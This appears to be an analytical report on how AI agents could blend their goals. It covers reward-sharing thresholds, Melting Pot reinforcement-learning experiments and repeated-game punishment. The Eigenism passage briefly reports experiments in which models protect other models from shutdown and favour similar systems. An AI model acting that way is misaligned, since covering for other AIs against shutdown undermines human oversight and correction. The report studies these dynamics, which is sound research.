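An agent in a group of 100 that keeps only 2.9% of its earnings still values its own reward three times as much as any one partner's. If everyone cooperates, the exchange doesn't make the agent poorer, because it receives as much from the others as it gives away. The percentage is low because the harm from each defection is spread thinly across the group. If a defector instead took 3 from every partner, each agent could keep 75% in a group of any size (own calculation).

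Agents that rewrite their goals have no such budget, because the weights in a goal don't have to add up to 1. But their concern for the group as a whole still grows with its size, so a weight that looks mostly selfish in a pair can lead to large sacrifices in a large group. For example, an agent that puts weight 1/3 on each of 99 partners would give up a full unit of its own payoff to bring each of them 0.04 (own calculation).

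### Sharing only with the agents that matter

Equal division makes an agent give away more reward than necessary when some partners have no influence on it. In another three-player game from Willis and colleagues, the players form a ring, and each player's cooperation gives 3 only to the next player. With equal division, each player can still keep only 3/5 of its reward. If each shares only with the player whose cooperation benefits it, it can keep 3/4, as in the two-player game.

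Willis and colleagues extend this to larger groups by drawing a graph of who affects whom and having connected players play a two-player game. For their prisoner's dilemma with ten players, the formulas give these shares (own calculation):

| Who affects whom | Equal division | Targeted payments |
|---|---|---|
| Each player helps the next one in a ring | 25% | 75% |
| Each player helps all the others equally | 25% | 25% |
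| Players in a circle help near neighbours most | 25% | falls towards 43% as the group grows |
| One "tycoon" plays with everyone, the rest only with the tycoon | 25% | 25% |

In the ring, the share kept is 75% for any number of players. In the circle, every player affects every other, but the effect halves with each step of distance. Paying only the two nearest neighbours is enough in a very large circle, because more distant players have their own neighbours to give them a reason to cooperate. When everyone affects everyone equally, targeting payments at particular players doesn't help, and the share kept falls towards zero as the group grows.

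The tycoon has to motivate every other player from its own rewards, so it can keep only 25% of them. The other players can't keep more than 25% of theirs either, because each can keep at most three times the share the tycoon offers it. Each needs to give the tycoon only about 8%, but must also give away the remaining 67%, and the choice of recipient can leave some players with much more reward than others.

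Chicken and the stag hunt (a game in which cooperating is best if the partner cooperates too) follow the same pattern at lower shares. In the ring, for example, each player can keep 2/3 instead of 3/4. In a three-player game with irregular payoffs, targeted payments raised the share from 36% to 49%. Each extra player roughly tripled the time Willis and colleagues' method took to find the best payments, though, and with 17 players it took 86 seconds on a laptop.

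In some games, equal division cannot make the best group outcome dominant. In one that Willis and colleagues call Too Many Cooks in Prison, three players do best as a group when exactly two of them cooperate. The players' positions are identical, and equal division keeps them identical, so there is no basis for choosing which one should defect. When each player keeps 3/5 of its own rewards, all three of the best outcomes are equilibria, but none is dominant. Unequal payments can make one of them dominant if the players agree beforehand who will defect and the player that keeps the least keeps only 3/11. Agents whose goals all used the same weights would have the same problem.

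### When more concern for others makes things worse

In some games, selfish agents reach the best outcome and partly altruistic ones may not. Simple examples come from congestion games, in which agents slow each other down by using the same road or machine. Suppose agent A's data is on server 1 and agent B's is on server 2. A job takes one minute if it has a server to itself and two if it shares. Running a job away from its data adds 1.5 minutes.

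Now suppose the agents begin with their jobs on the wrong servers, A's on server 2 and B's on server 1. Each job takes 2.5 minutes. If A moves its job to server 1, that job takes 2 minutes, but B's job has to share the server and takes 3.5. A selfish A moves anyway. B then does best to move its job to server 2, and each job takes one minute.

An altruistic A might stay where it is, because moving would save A half a minute but delay B by a full minute. If each agent gives the other's time a weight above 1/2, both stay put, and the jobs take five minutes in total instead of two. A fully shared goal doesn't help, because a move by one agent alone raises the total from 5 to 5.5 minutes (own calculation).

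If one agent were selfish, it would move first, and its altruistic partner would then move too, since that would speed up both jobs. A message would also get both agents to move, because each wants to move if the other does. The harm depends on the starting point, as agents that start on the right servers have no reason to leave. Still, the example shows that the share of gains captured does not always rise with the weight, because concern for others can stop an agent from taking a step that would hurt its partner at first but help the partner later.

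### Copies that each care about "me"

Copies of an agent start out with the same goal, but they can still need blending because a selfish term refers to a different individual in each copy. In the copying example from the discussion under *Where do selfish values come from?*, the copy that chooses therefore keeps 1 unit of pleasure for itself, although the original hoped it would give the other copy 2.

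Suppose the original also put weight α on every other agent, including any future copy. The chooser then values the gift at 2α and makes the gift if α is at least 1/2. If α is 0.4, it values the gift at 0.8 and keeps the unit for itself, against the original's wishes.

A weight of 1/2 is enough for this choice but not for every choice like it. As with favours between partners, a chooser with any weight below 1 will refuse some gifts that are worth more to the recipient than to the giver, and the original would want all of those gifts made (own calculation).

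The copies can agree even when the weights are unequal. If the original wrote into both of them that copy 1 counts for 1 and copy 2 for 0.5, they would agree about every choice, even though copy 2 would be working mainly for copy 1. They disagree only when the weights depend on which copy is applying them. *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023) includes this difficulty in a list of open problems, stating that indexical values "are not reflectively consistent".

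Copying can also disrupt a blend that two agents have already made. Suppose A and B each put weight 0.7 on the other's payoff, enough to cooperate on the shared server, and A then copies itself. If A's goal is "my payoff plus 0.7 times B's payoff", neither copy gives the other's payoff any weight, so the copies cooperate with B but defect against each other.

B has a problem too, because its goal refers to "A's payoff" and there are now two As. If B gives each of them weight 0.7, their combined weight is greater than the weight B gives its own payoff. B would give up 1 unit so that both copies could gain 0.8 each, which it would not do for a single A (own calculation). A would then have a reason to copy itself. The agents could prevent this by fixing one total weight for A and all its copies. Full replacement also needs such a rule, but it doesn't set the copies against each other if the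 goal specifies which payoffs count without using the word "my".

Weights could also depend on how much two agents have in common. *Eigenism* (Hendrycks, 2026) proposes that an agent should add up the wellbeing of all beings, weighted by each being's "connectedness" to the agent. Egoism is the extreme case in which connectedness is 1 for the running instance and 0 for everyone else, and utilitarianism is the case in which it is 1 for everyone.

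In the simplest version of the proposal, an agent's identity consists of separate pieces of information, such as memories and skills. A being's connectedness to the agent is the fraction of those pieces it carries, with the credit for each piece divided among all the beings that carry it. Knowledge shared by millions of systems therefore counts for almost nothing, while a private memory counts in full.

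Two identical copies each get a connectedness of 1/2, so each values the other as much as itself and the chooser gives the 2 units away. As the copies gather separate memories, each starts to favour itself. If they share a fraction f of the chooser's identity and nobody else carries any of it, the chooser's weight on the other copy relative to itself is f/(2 − f). The copies can no longer sustain cooperation on the shared server once f falls below 4/5, and the chooser stops giving the 2 units away below 2/3 (own calculation).

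So the proposal delays the split between copies but doesn't prevent it. Before the copying, the original would still have reason to fix equal weights in both copies. Connectedness also does little for two agents with unrelated histories, which most need a way to end a conflict. Hendrycks predicts that highly capable AIs will come to care about others in this way, and cites experiments in which models favour systems with similar traits and protect other models from shutdown. Those results fit the prediction, but they don't show that the models' concern follows the formula.

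### Experiments in Melting Pot

The thresholds so far come from games with two actions per agent that are small enough to solve on paper. In richer settings, agents can cooperate to varying degrees, and the effects of an action may appear much later. In *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) measured how much sharing learning agents need in such settings.

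They first illustrate partial cooperation with a public fund. Each of n players has one dollar. The fund multiplies contributions by a high factor up to some limit and by a lower factor above it, then divides the proceeds equally. An agent contributes as long as the factor divided by n exceeds the share it keeps. Suppose there are four players, and the factor is 3 for the first half-dollar and 1.5 for the second. Players that keep less than 75% of their rewards contribute the first half-dollar, which produces 80% of the possible gain. They contribute the rest only if they keep less than 37.5% (own calculation).

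The experiments used three environments from Melting Pot, a collection of simulated worlds for testing how agents behave together. Each agent had its own small neural network and learned through Proximal Policy Optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement-learning method. The agents first trained selfishly while Willis and colleagues added players one at a time. The researchers then lowered the share of reward each agent kept in steps, training the agents for 9,000 episodes at each step. They repeated the whole process with five random seeds.

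Training deliberately started from selfish agents, because if agents with selfish habits learned to cooperate at a given share, cooperation was probably the only stable result at that share. For each environment, the threshold was the largest share at which the group's total reward was not statistically worse than the best total measured at any share.

In Commons Harvest, seven agents pick apples, and each apple is worth 1. Apples grow back faster when more are left nearby, but a patch that the agents strip bare never recovers. The picker gets the whole apple, while slower regrowth hurts everyone. Selfish groups of two to four agents kept the patches alive. In groups of five to seven, each agent bore so little of the harm from overpicking that the agents stripped the patches and their rewards collapsed.

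In Clean Up, seven agents pick apples that grow only if the nearby river is clean enough. Cleaning the river earns nothing and takes an agent away from the apples.

The table shows the average total reward of the seven agents near the threshold. The weights in the second column were calculated for this report from the ratios that Willis and colleagues used.

| Share kept | Weight on each partner | Commons Harvest | Clean Up |
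|---|---|---|---|
| 0.46 | 0.20 | 208 | |
| 0.33 | 0.33 | 295 | 3,646 |
| 0.29 | 0.40 | 540 | 4,173 |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 510 | 4,613 |
| 0.22 | 0.60 | 524 | 4,289 |
| 0.18 | 0.75 | | 4,313 |

The sharp rise from 295 to 540 occurred in Commons Harvest, where Willis and colleagues place the threshold between 0.29 and 0.33. The standard deviation across runs fell from 171 to 45 because all five had now recovered. In Clean Up the reward rose more gradually, and the threshold lies between 0.25 and 0.29. These thresholds correspond to weights between 1/3 and 0.4 in Commons Harvest and between 0.4 and 0.5 in Clean Up (own calculation), so the agents performed at their best while still valuing their own reward at least twice as much as any one partner's. The exact thresholds are uncertain because there were only five runs and a few widely spaced shares.

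After reward sharing began in Clean Up, one agent became a full-time cleaner. It picked no apples and got its reward from its share of what the others picked. Before sharing, three agents had cleaned at the start of each episode, left when apples appeared, and returned only when apples stopped growing.

In Externality Mushrooms, five agents eat mushrooms that reward different agents. A red one gives 1 to the eater, a green one gives 2 split among everyone, and a blue one gives 3 split among everyone except the eater. Eating an orange one destroys red ones. Sharing rewards slightly lowered the total reward, so there was no threshold to find.

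Willis and colleagues conclude that this environment isn't a social dilemma. Eating a mushroom makes more of the same colour grow, so even a selfish agent eventually benefits from eating green ones, because the others then eat more green ones too. Agents trained with PPO learned this only when Willis and colleagues added the players gradually. Agents that started in the full group ate mostly red mushrooms and received little reward, though each would have benefited from switching to green ones. They failed because they hadn't learned what was good for them, as their goals did not conflict enough to cause the failure.

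Even with a fully shared reward, seven agents in Commons Harvest picked fewer apples than a single agent did alone. They would all have earned more if one had used the lone agent's strategy while the other six sat in a corner, but they never found this arrangement.

In a further test, Willis and colleagues started from agents that had only trained alone. Without sharing, groups of these agents again failed to cooperate. They succeeded with full sharing, at the threshold share, and at a share slightly above the threshold, where they learned more slowly. The threshold therefore partly measures how much sharing it takes to break selfish habits, so agents without those habits may need less.

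### Why a middle weight can train better than a full one

In the test with agents that had trained alone, groups at the threshold share performed best in both dilemmas, ahead of groups that shared everything. A shared goal should not do worse than a partial one if the agents know what their actions lead to. Learning agents have to find this out from their rewards, and a fully shared reward makes that harder. Du, Leibo and colleagues (2023) explain in *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* that an agent can't tell from a single team reward whether it or a teammate earned it. Individual rewards are easier to learn from, but leave agents many ways to settle into a bad outcome. Partial sharing may work well because it keeps some of the clearer individual signal while reducing conflict between agents.

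Agents can also be trained to value fairness as well as the total reward. Xu, Braud and colleagues (2026), in *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games*, trained seven agents this way in Clean Up. Each agent maximised the logarithm of its own expected reward plus α times the sum of the logarithms of the others' expected rewards. Because a logarithm rises more slowly at higher values, an extra apple counts for more if it goes to an agent with few.

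Using logarithms can greatly lower the weight that agents need. Suppose the sucker's payoff on the shared server were 1 instead of 0, with the other payoffs unchanged. Mutual cooperation would need α of at least 0.8 with ordinary weights but only about 0.29 with logarithms, because defection would leave the partner with very little (own calculation). But the result depends on where the payoff scale puts zero. Adding 10 to every payoff would leave the ordinary threshold at 0.8 and raise the logarithmic one to about 0.59 (own calculation). Since a utility function has no natural zero, two AIs would have to agree on one before they could blend their goals this way.

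Xu and colleagues compared the two kinds of goal at full weight. Agents that maximised the plain sum collected about 40 apples per episode, nearly all of them picked by two agents. Agents that maximised the sum of logarithms collected about 120 and shared them fairly evenly. When they varied the weight on the sum of logarithms, 0.7 gave the most apples and full weight gave the fewest. A weight of 0.2 also lowered the harvest, because the agents put too little effort into coordinating the cleaning. With a different learning algorithm, a weight of 0.5 worked best, though the results were very noisy.

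These figures seem to conflict with the Melting Pot results, where full sharing led to cooperation in Clean Up. The amount of training may explain much of the difference. Xu and colleagues trained for 300,000 steps in episodes of 100 steps, while Willis and colleagues used 18 million steps at each stage, in episodes of 2,000 steps. Agents with a fully shared reward may need more training to learn which of their actions help.

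An earlier experiment also found benefits from combining altruism with fairness. In *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022) trained pairs of agents in a version of Clean Up where cleaning failed half the time. After searching for good settings, they gave each agent's own reward a weight of 0.3 and its partner's 0.7, and added a preference for equal rewards. Each agent thus valued its partner's reward more than twice as much as its own, which goes beyond full replacement.

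In the pairs with the fairness preference, both agents cleaned regularly in nine of ten runs. When the agents were selfish or maximised the average of both rewards, one of them did all the cleaning in every run. The pairs with the fairness preference earned a total reward of 0.31 per step, compared with 0.18 for those that maximised the average and 0.12 for the selfish pairs. Altruism did most to increase the cleaning, and the fairness preference did most to spread the work and the apples evenly. When Wei and colleagues made the altruism extreme, the agents shared both the work and the apples much less equally.

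The best weight in these experiments ranged from 0.4 to more than 2, depending on the environment, the fairness term and the learning method. The experiments still give a practical reason to stop short of full replacement when agents must learn from experience. That reason would be weaker for agents that already understand how their actions affect one another.

### Training a reward and choosing a goal

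In all of these experiments, researchers, not the agents, set the rewards. The results show how agents behave once they have a stake in each other's success, but not whether selfish agents would agree to take one. Willis and colleagues warned that independent agents may have no rational reason to adopt an added concern for others. They proposed reward exchange partly because it lets agents trade what they earn instead of changing what they want.

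The learning algorithm receives the same rewards whether a contract redistributes the apples or someone rewrites the agent's goal. In either case, at a share of 0.29, an agent in Commons Harvest receives 0.29 for each apple it picks and about 0.12 for each apple a partner picks. The results are therefore relevant to both methods, but they don't show which is easier to arrange.

The agents also all changed together and by the same amount. Willis and colleagues did test mixed groups in Commons Harvest, combining agents trained selfishly with agents trained to share rewards. Each extra cooperative agent raised the group's total. But however many others cooperated, a selfish agent picked more apples for itself than it would have by cooperating. Judged by its original goal, an agent would do best if all the others changed and it did not.

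A changed reward also doesn't necessarily produce a changed goal. The cooperative agents in Commons Harvest tended to leave the last apple in a patch. They might have learned to value their partners' harvests, or just not to take last apples. One could test this by moving them to a world where helping a partner requires different behavior. An agent that cared about its partners would look for the new way to help, while one with only the habit would keep leaving the last apple.

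An agent that plans from an explicit goal could change its plan as soon as it gave its partners more weight, without needing thousands of episodes to unlearn old behavior. It might therefore cooperate at a lower weight than the trained agents needed. But a good planner might also find profitable ways to defect that small networks never discover, which would raise the required weight.

Language-model agents fall in between. They can reason about a new instruction immediately, but they also have habits from training. If OpenAI did train the agents in the Hugging Face incident on a shared group reward, their sacrifices for one another could reflect real concern for the group or a habit that earned reward in training. The difference would matter to a partner relying on them in an unfamiliar situation.

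## Repeated dealings: how a partial weight changes temptation and punishment

When two agents share a server for months, each can respond to what the other did earlier. Even selfish agents then have a reason to cooperate, because an agent that cheats today may lose its partner's cooperation tomorrow. Putting some weight on the partner's payoff makes cheating less tempting, but it can also make an agent reluctant to punish a partner that cheats. A small weight therefore sometimes makes cooperation harder to sustain.

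### How selfish agents sustain cooperation

The simplest threat is grim trigger, in which each agent cooperates until someone defects and from then on always defects. Whether it works depends on the discount factor δ, which measures how much the next round counts relative to this one. In *Communication in the Infinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023), δ is the probability that there will be another round. The agents play two rounds on average at δ = 1/2 and ten at δ = 0.9.

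Suppose δ is 1/2 and A is selfish. If both agents keep cooperating on the shared server, A gets 6 in each of two expected rounds, or 12. If A defects now, it gets 10 in this round and 2 in the one further round it can expect, which is also 12. With any higher δ, A loses more by cheating than it gains. The general condition is

δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

A threat also has to be credible, meaning that the agents would want to carry it out if someone cheated. Grim trigger is credible for selfish agents, because each does best to defect if it expects the other to defect.

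*Evolutionary games on graphs* describes general results by Friedman (1971) and Fudenberg and Maskin (1986) showing that sufficiently patient players can reach efficient outcomes in infinitely repeated games. The paper adds that these games have many other equilibria, including permanent defection. Threats of punishment also work only if each agent can see what the other did and neither knows which round will be the last.

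Selfish learning agents can find such arrangements without help. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) reviews research in which reinforcement learners that saw only their own payoffs came to charge prices above the competitive level. It also cites a study of German petrol stations, which found that in local markets with two firms, profit margins rose once both used pricing software, but not when only one did. So in repeated dealings, blending has to improve on what selfish agents can already achieve, which may be far better than mutual defection.

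### Less temptation and milder punishment

Bernheim and Stark (1988), in *Altruism within the Family Reconsidered*, argued that altruists struggle to enforce agreements because they may be very reluctant to punish betrayal. Alger and Weibull rework that paper's main example, in which two players each own a good and need some of both. Each player can keep at most 99% of its own good. A player that keeps a fraction x of its own good and receives a fraction y of its partner's gets a material payoff of (xy)^(1/4). The players' combined payoff is highest when each gives away half.

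In a single encounter, selfish players keep 99%. Players with weight α on each other's payoff keep 1/(1 + α), which is 90% at a weight of 1/9 and two thirds at a weight of 1/2. Suppose the players agree to share equally in every round, and to return to their single-encounter behaviour for good if either cheats. The table shows the effect of this threat, with gains and losses that include each player's concern for its partner (own calculation from Alger and Weibull's formulas).

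| Weight α | Gain from cheating once | Loss in each later round | δ needed | Share of gains captured with no agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.13 | 0.39 | 0.25 | 0% |
| 1/9 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.33 | 59% |
| 1/2 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.39 | 95% |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% |

A weight of 1/9 cuts the gain from cheating by a third but the loss from punishment by more than half, so players must be more patient than selfish ones to sustain cooperation. Alger and Weibull say the required discount factor δ rises by 40%, though their formula gives about a third. The required δ approaches 0.4 as the weight approaches 1, but drops to zero at exactly 1 because nobody gains by cheating.

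Altruists share fairly well even without an agreement, which makes the punishment mild but also limits the loss when an agreement fails. At δ = 0.3, selfish players can enforce equal sharing and capture all the gains. Players with weight 1/2 can't enforce it with this threat, but they lose only 5% of the gains. Players with weight 1/9 may lose 41% if they can't enforce a less ambitious agreement either.

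### The gap on the shared server

The same two effects work differently on the shared server. An agent with weight α that cheats once gains 4 − 6α by its blended goal. Each later round of mutual defection lowers its blended payoff by 4 + 4α, because it counts its partner's loss as well as its own. Concern for the partner therefore makes punishment a stronger deterrent, as long as both agents would carry it out (own calculation).

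Alger and Weibull give the general condition for grim trigger as

δ ≥ [T − R − α(R − S)] / [T − P − α(P − S)].

For the server this is (2 − 3α)/(4 − α), which falls from 1/2 for selfish agents to 1/3 at a weight of 1/4. Above 1/4, the threat of endless defection stops being credible, because an agent's partner can work out that the agent would rather be exploited than defect as well.

Once the weight reaches 2/3, the agents cooperate without any threat, however patient they are. Alger and Weibull conclude that sufficiently patient agents can also sustain cooperation at weights up to 1/4, but that agents with weights between 1/4 and 2/3 cannot, however patient they are. If they are right, partial blending could be worse than none. Patient selfish agents would get 6 each in every round, while agents with weight 1/2 would be left with a game of Chicken, in which one may exploit the other indefinitely.

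The gap appears only in prisoner's dilemmas where T − R is greater than P − S, as it is on the server. If R is 8 and P is 4, there is no gap, because agents cooperate without threats once the weight reaches 1/4, and the threat to defect stays credible up to 2/3. The required δ falls from 1/3 for selfish agents to 0.21 at a weight of 0.1, and reaches zero at 1/4 (own calculation).

Alger and Weibull's cut-offs imply that moralists, who give some weight to what would happen if their partner acted as they do, also have a gap in games like the server dilemma, though a narrower one. Moralists can credibly threaten to defect only up to a weight of 1/3, and they cooperate without threats only from 1/2 (own calculation). This contradicts Alger and Weibull's statement that moralists avoid the gap in such games.

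### A punishment that altruists would carry out

Alger and Weibull consider only grim trigger, but a different punishment closes the gap. In the middle range, the single encounter has two equilibria in which one agent defects and the other cooperates. The agents can therefore agree that if either one cheats, it must cooperate from then on while its partner defects.

Both agents would go along with this, since neither could do better by changing its own action alone. The punishment also hurts the cheat, which values each round of it at 10α instead of the 6 + 6α it would get from mutual cooperation. Cheating brings 10 once, so the agents keep cooperating if

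6 + 6α ≥ (1 − δ) × 10 + δ × 10α, or δ ≥ (4 − 6α) / (10 − 10α).

At α = 1/2, a δ of 0.2 is enough, compared with 0.5 for selfish agents (own calculation).

The table compares this punishment with grim trigger and with a third option, in which the agents respond to cheating by playing the equilibrium where both choose at random (own calculation).

| Weight α | δ needed with grim trigger | δ needed if the cheat must give way | δ needed if both randomise |
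|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | not credible | not available |
| 0.1 | 0.44 | not credible | not available |
| 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 0.3 | never works | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| 0.5 | never works | 0.20 | 0.43 |
| 0.6 | never works | 0.10 | 0.47 |
| 2/3 or more | no threat needed | no threat needed | no threat needed |

No punishment is harsher than making the cheat cooperate while its partner defects. Even if its partner defects in every round, an agent in the middle range can always respond by cooperating, which it values at 10α. So with the right punishment, the patience agents need on the server falls steadily from 1/2 to zero as the weight rises. The gap comes from grim trigger rather than from partial blending itself.

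Making the cheat give way also removes the victim's reason to end the punishment early. Under grim trigger, two selfish agents would both gain by forgiving the offence and starting again, since each would get 6 per round instead of 2, and a cheat might count on that. Under the one-sided punishment, the victim gets 10 per round, which is more than the 6 it would get by forgiving.

The punishment doesn't have to last forever either. With weight 1/2, an agent that cheats gains 1 by its blended goal and loses 4 in the next round if it has to give way. One round of restitution followed by a return to cooperation is therefore enough to deter cheating if δ is at least 1/4. If an agent defects by mistake, the pair's total falls by 2 in each of two rounds. Under grim trigger, it would fall by 8 in every later round (own calculation).

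One practical difficulty is that the agents must agree in advance on who gives way. Otherwise, a stubborn cheat might keep defecting in the hope that its victim yields first. Agents that randomise avoid this problem and still need no more patience than selfish agents do. The other difficulty is that victims profit from the punishment, so an agent that could falsely accuse its partner of cheating would want to do so. This makes reliable records of past behaviour more important than under grim trigger, where punishment hurts both sides.

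### When small gifts cost almost nothing

The server offers only two actions. When agents can cooperate to varying degrees, altruists may already cooperate a good deal without an agreement, as they do in the sharing game. Nakao's *Can Altruism Hinder Cooperation?* (2008) examines when this makes agreements harder to enforce. In the model, two players each choose the size of a gift, a, which is worth a to the partner and costs the giver c(a). If either player cheats, both permanently return to the gifts they would give in a single encounter.

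Whether concern for the partner makes cooperation easier depends on how the cost of a gift rises with its size. If the cost is the square of the gift, concern always makes cooperation easier. If it is the fourth power, small gifts cost almost nothing, and players with an intermediate weight need the most patience. The table gives the δ that players need to sustain the best possible gifts (own calculation from Nakao's model).

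| Weight α | Cost is the square of the gift | Cost is the fourth power |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.48 | 0.36 |
| 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| just below 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

With the fourth-power cost, a player with weight 0.1 gives 46% of the ideal gift in a single encounter. The pair then captures 60% of the possible gains without an agreement, so neither would lose much if the agreement collapsed. With the square cost, the same player gives only 10% of the ideal gift and the pair captures 19%, so the threat of ending the agreement remains strong (own calculation). Nakao proves that a small weight always makes agreements harder to enforce if the cost of an additional gift rises very slowly at first.

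Players can do better by aiming for less than the ideal gift. With the fourth-power cost, a pair aiming for two thirds of it needs no agreement once the weight reaches about 0.3, because both already give that much (own calculation). Nakao concludes that cooperation is hardest at intermediate weights, where players are too kind to punish effectively but not kind enough to cooperate unprompted.

Nakao cites empirical evidence from group lending, in which borrowers are jointly responsible for each other's loans. Guinnane found that a system that had worked well in rural Germany failed in Ireland, and argued that borrowers there were too close to punish defaulters. Ahlin and Townsend found a negative relationship between altruism and repayment in Thailand. These results fit the theory, but they don't isolate the effect of altruism on punishment, because close neighbours differ from strangers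 in many other ways.

### When the harshest credible punishment isn't enough

A better punishment made partial blending work on the server. Povey (2020), in *Socially Optimal Altruism in a Game of Sequential Punishment*, shows that this isn't always possible. In the game, players move one after another, once each. A player can gain between 0 and 1 by imposing a loss of 1 on someone else.

Povey illustrates this with an island where people sit in adjoining gardens and finish their beers one at a time. Each can walk to the bin or throw the bottle into a neighbour's garden. If someone throws a bottle, everyone who later finishes a beer is supposed to throw theirs into the offender's garden. Anyone who refuses becomes the next target, so the islanders can push one another to punish more harshly than they would like.

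Altruism makes people less tempted to throw bottles, but also less willing to punish offenders by throwing bottles into their gardens. The punishment also seems less severe to an offender who cares about others, because a bottle that lands in the offender's garden is one that doesn't land in a neighbour's. Povey proves that however patient the islanders are, a weight close enough to 1 but still below it makes a litter-free island impossible. A weight of exactly 1 makes it possible again, since nobody wants to throw a bottle for a benefit smaller than the harm.

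Suppose the benefit from throwing is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Selfish islanders can then keep the island clean if δ is at least 1/2. The best weight is about 0.42, which lowers the required δ to about 0.42. Cooperation breaks down above a weight of 0.6 when δ = 1/2, but only above about 0.96 when δ = 0.9 (own calculation from Povey's conditions).

Even without punishment, an islander with weight α throws a bottle only when the benefit exceeds α. The islanders then capture 1 − (1 − α)² of the possible gains, which is 84% at a weight of 0.6 and 99.8% at 0.96 (own calculation). Povey argues that the loss from a breakdown in cooperation will often be significant. In this example, it is significant for impatient islanders, but patient ones lose cooperation only at weights where they would capture almost all the gains without it.

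The server and the island give different results because they contain different kinds of temptation. On the server, a weight of 2/3 rules out cheating. On the island, some acts bring the actor a benefit almost as large as the harm they cause, so no weight below 1 rules out all of them. Islanders with a weight near 1 still face a few small temptations and have almost no ability to punish.

### Whether altruists want to punish

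In the models so far, agents punish because each expects the other to follow the agreed plan. People also punish out of anger. *Is altruism bad for cooperation?* (Hwang and Bowles, 2012) studies a group whose members contribute to a common project and can then give up some of their own payoff to harm those who contributed too little. The game is played only once, so punishment cannot change anyone's future behaviour. Members punish because they feel hostile towards free-riders, and altruism towards everyone in the group softens that hostility.

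Let a be the strength of a member's altruism and λ the strength of its desire to repay others' behaviour in kind. A member avoids punishment by contributing at least (λ − a)/(2λ) of the maximum. This threshold falls as altruism rises, so over some range members contribute just enough to avoid punishment, and contribute less as the group becomes more altruistic.

For example, suppose each unit contributed returns 0.2 to every member and λ is 0.15. As altruism a rises from 0 to 0.09, contributions fall from 50% of the maximum to 20%, which is what selfish members would give if nobody punished them. Contributions then rise again, but only to about 39% at the highest altruism the model allows (own calculation). Hwang and Bowles show that the harmful range is wider when the desire to repay is stronger, because the group then relies more on punishment.

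Two cited studies had results in the same direction. Among American students, each additional standard deviation of altruism was associated with 0.13 standard deviations less spending on punishment. Russian adults who contributed more to the group punished low contributors less.

This result may not carry over to AI agents. An agent that maximises its own payoff plus α times its partner's has no anger that altruism could reduce. Hwang and Bowles note that if members punished in order to change behaviour, altruism could make them punish more, because they would count the benefits to everyone else. They consider this motive unrealistic for people, but it describes a planning agent fairly well. The result is more relevant to language models, which may have learned human attitudes to free-riders from their training text.

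Cooperation also depends on what each agent believes about the other's weight. *Social Preferences and Cooperation* (2026) objects that the standard models assume each player knows exactly how altruistic the other is, which is rarely realistic outside the laboratory. On the server, a pair with weight 0.3 could still cooperate under grim trigger if each agent wrongly believed that the other's weight was 0.2, because each would take the other's threat seriously and not test it. If they then inspected each other's goals, they would learn that both threats were empty, which would leave them worse off unless they had a better punishment ready.

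### Firms that own shares in their rivals

Economists have studied the same problem in firms that hold non-controlling shares in their competitors. These shares work much like reward exchange between agents. Here, cooperation means collusion against customers, so regulators want to know when the shares make collusion easier.

Malueg (1992) studied firms that choose quantities and found two conflicting effects. When a firm with a stake in its rival cheats, it loses part of what it takes from the rival. But such firms also compete less fiercely after collusion breaks down, so the breakdown is less of a threat. Pal and Petrakis report in *Asymmetric Passive Cross Ownership and Tacit Collusion* that Malueg found equal stakes help collusion if the demand curve is straight or bends outwards.

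Partial weights can make collusion only slightly easier to sustain. In the earlier example of two firms whose profit per unit is 12 minus total output, selfish firms need a δ of at least 9/17, or about 0.53, to sustain collusion. A weight of 1/2 on each other's profit lowers this to 0.51, and a weight just below 1 lowers it to 0.50 (own calculation). Unequal stakes can make collusion harder. In one of Pal and Petrakis's examples, the firms hold 10% and 42% of each other, and the required δ is 0.513. If the stakes change to 9% and 43%, it rises to 0.517. The firm with the larger stake does better than its rival when they compete, so it loses less if collusion breaks down.

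Stakes help collusion much more when firms compete on price. Gilo, Moshe and Spiegel (2006), in *Partial cross ownership and tacit collusion*, show that a larger stake in a rival never hinders collusion between otherwise identical firms. After collusion breaks down, the firms sell at cost and earn nothing whatever stakes they hold, so concern for the rival reduces the temptation to undercut without softening the punishment.

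Suppose two firms each own 25% of the other and could earn 100 between them by colluding. Their controlling shareholders get 50 each if both firms collude. If one firm undercuts, its controller gets 80 and the other controller gets 20. The minimum δ needed to sustain collusion falls from 0.5 without stakes to 0.375 (own calculation from Gilo and colleagues' example).

More generally, two firms that compete on price and put weight α on each other's profit can capture all the gains from cooperation if δ is at least (1 − α)/2 (own calculation). A weight of 1/2 therefore halves the patience they need. Partial blending can be valuable in a long relationship, although the same firms would capture none of the gains in a single encounter, even at a weight of 0.99.

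However, Gilo and colleagues find that if one firm holds no stake in any rival, the other firms' stakes have no effect on whether full collusion can last. That firm is as tempted to undercut as before, and one defector can ruin the agreement. A group of AI agents could face the same problem if one member kept a purely selfish goal.

*An experiment on partial cross-ownership in oligopolistic markets* (Benndorf and Odenkirchen, 2021) reports a laboratory test of price competition. When the same participants met repeatedly, firms with stakes in each other colluded more than firms without them. This result supports the theory in the case where stakes can't weaken punishment, but the experiment didn't test the quantity-setting case, where they can.

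Gilo and colleagues believe that the reduction in temptation usually dominates in practice, because firms would otherwise have no incentive to invest in rivals. This argument is weak, since a firm might buy shares in a rival because it expects them to pay well.

### When nothing needs punishing

Full replacement avoids these problems because an agent that cares only about the total gains nothing by cheating. Cooperation then doesn't depend on patience, so it works in a single encounter, in a final round, and between agents that can't observe each other.

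Cooperation based on a fully shared goal is also less vulnerable to mistakes. Suppose each round carries a 1% chance that one agent wrongly concludes the other has defected. Under grim trigger, cooperation lasts 100 rounds on average and then ends for good (own calculation). Agents with a fully shared goal have no reason to retaliate, so they keep cooperating after such a mistake.

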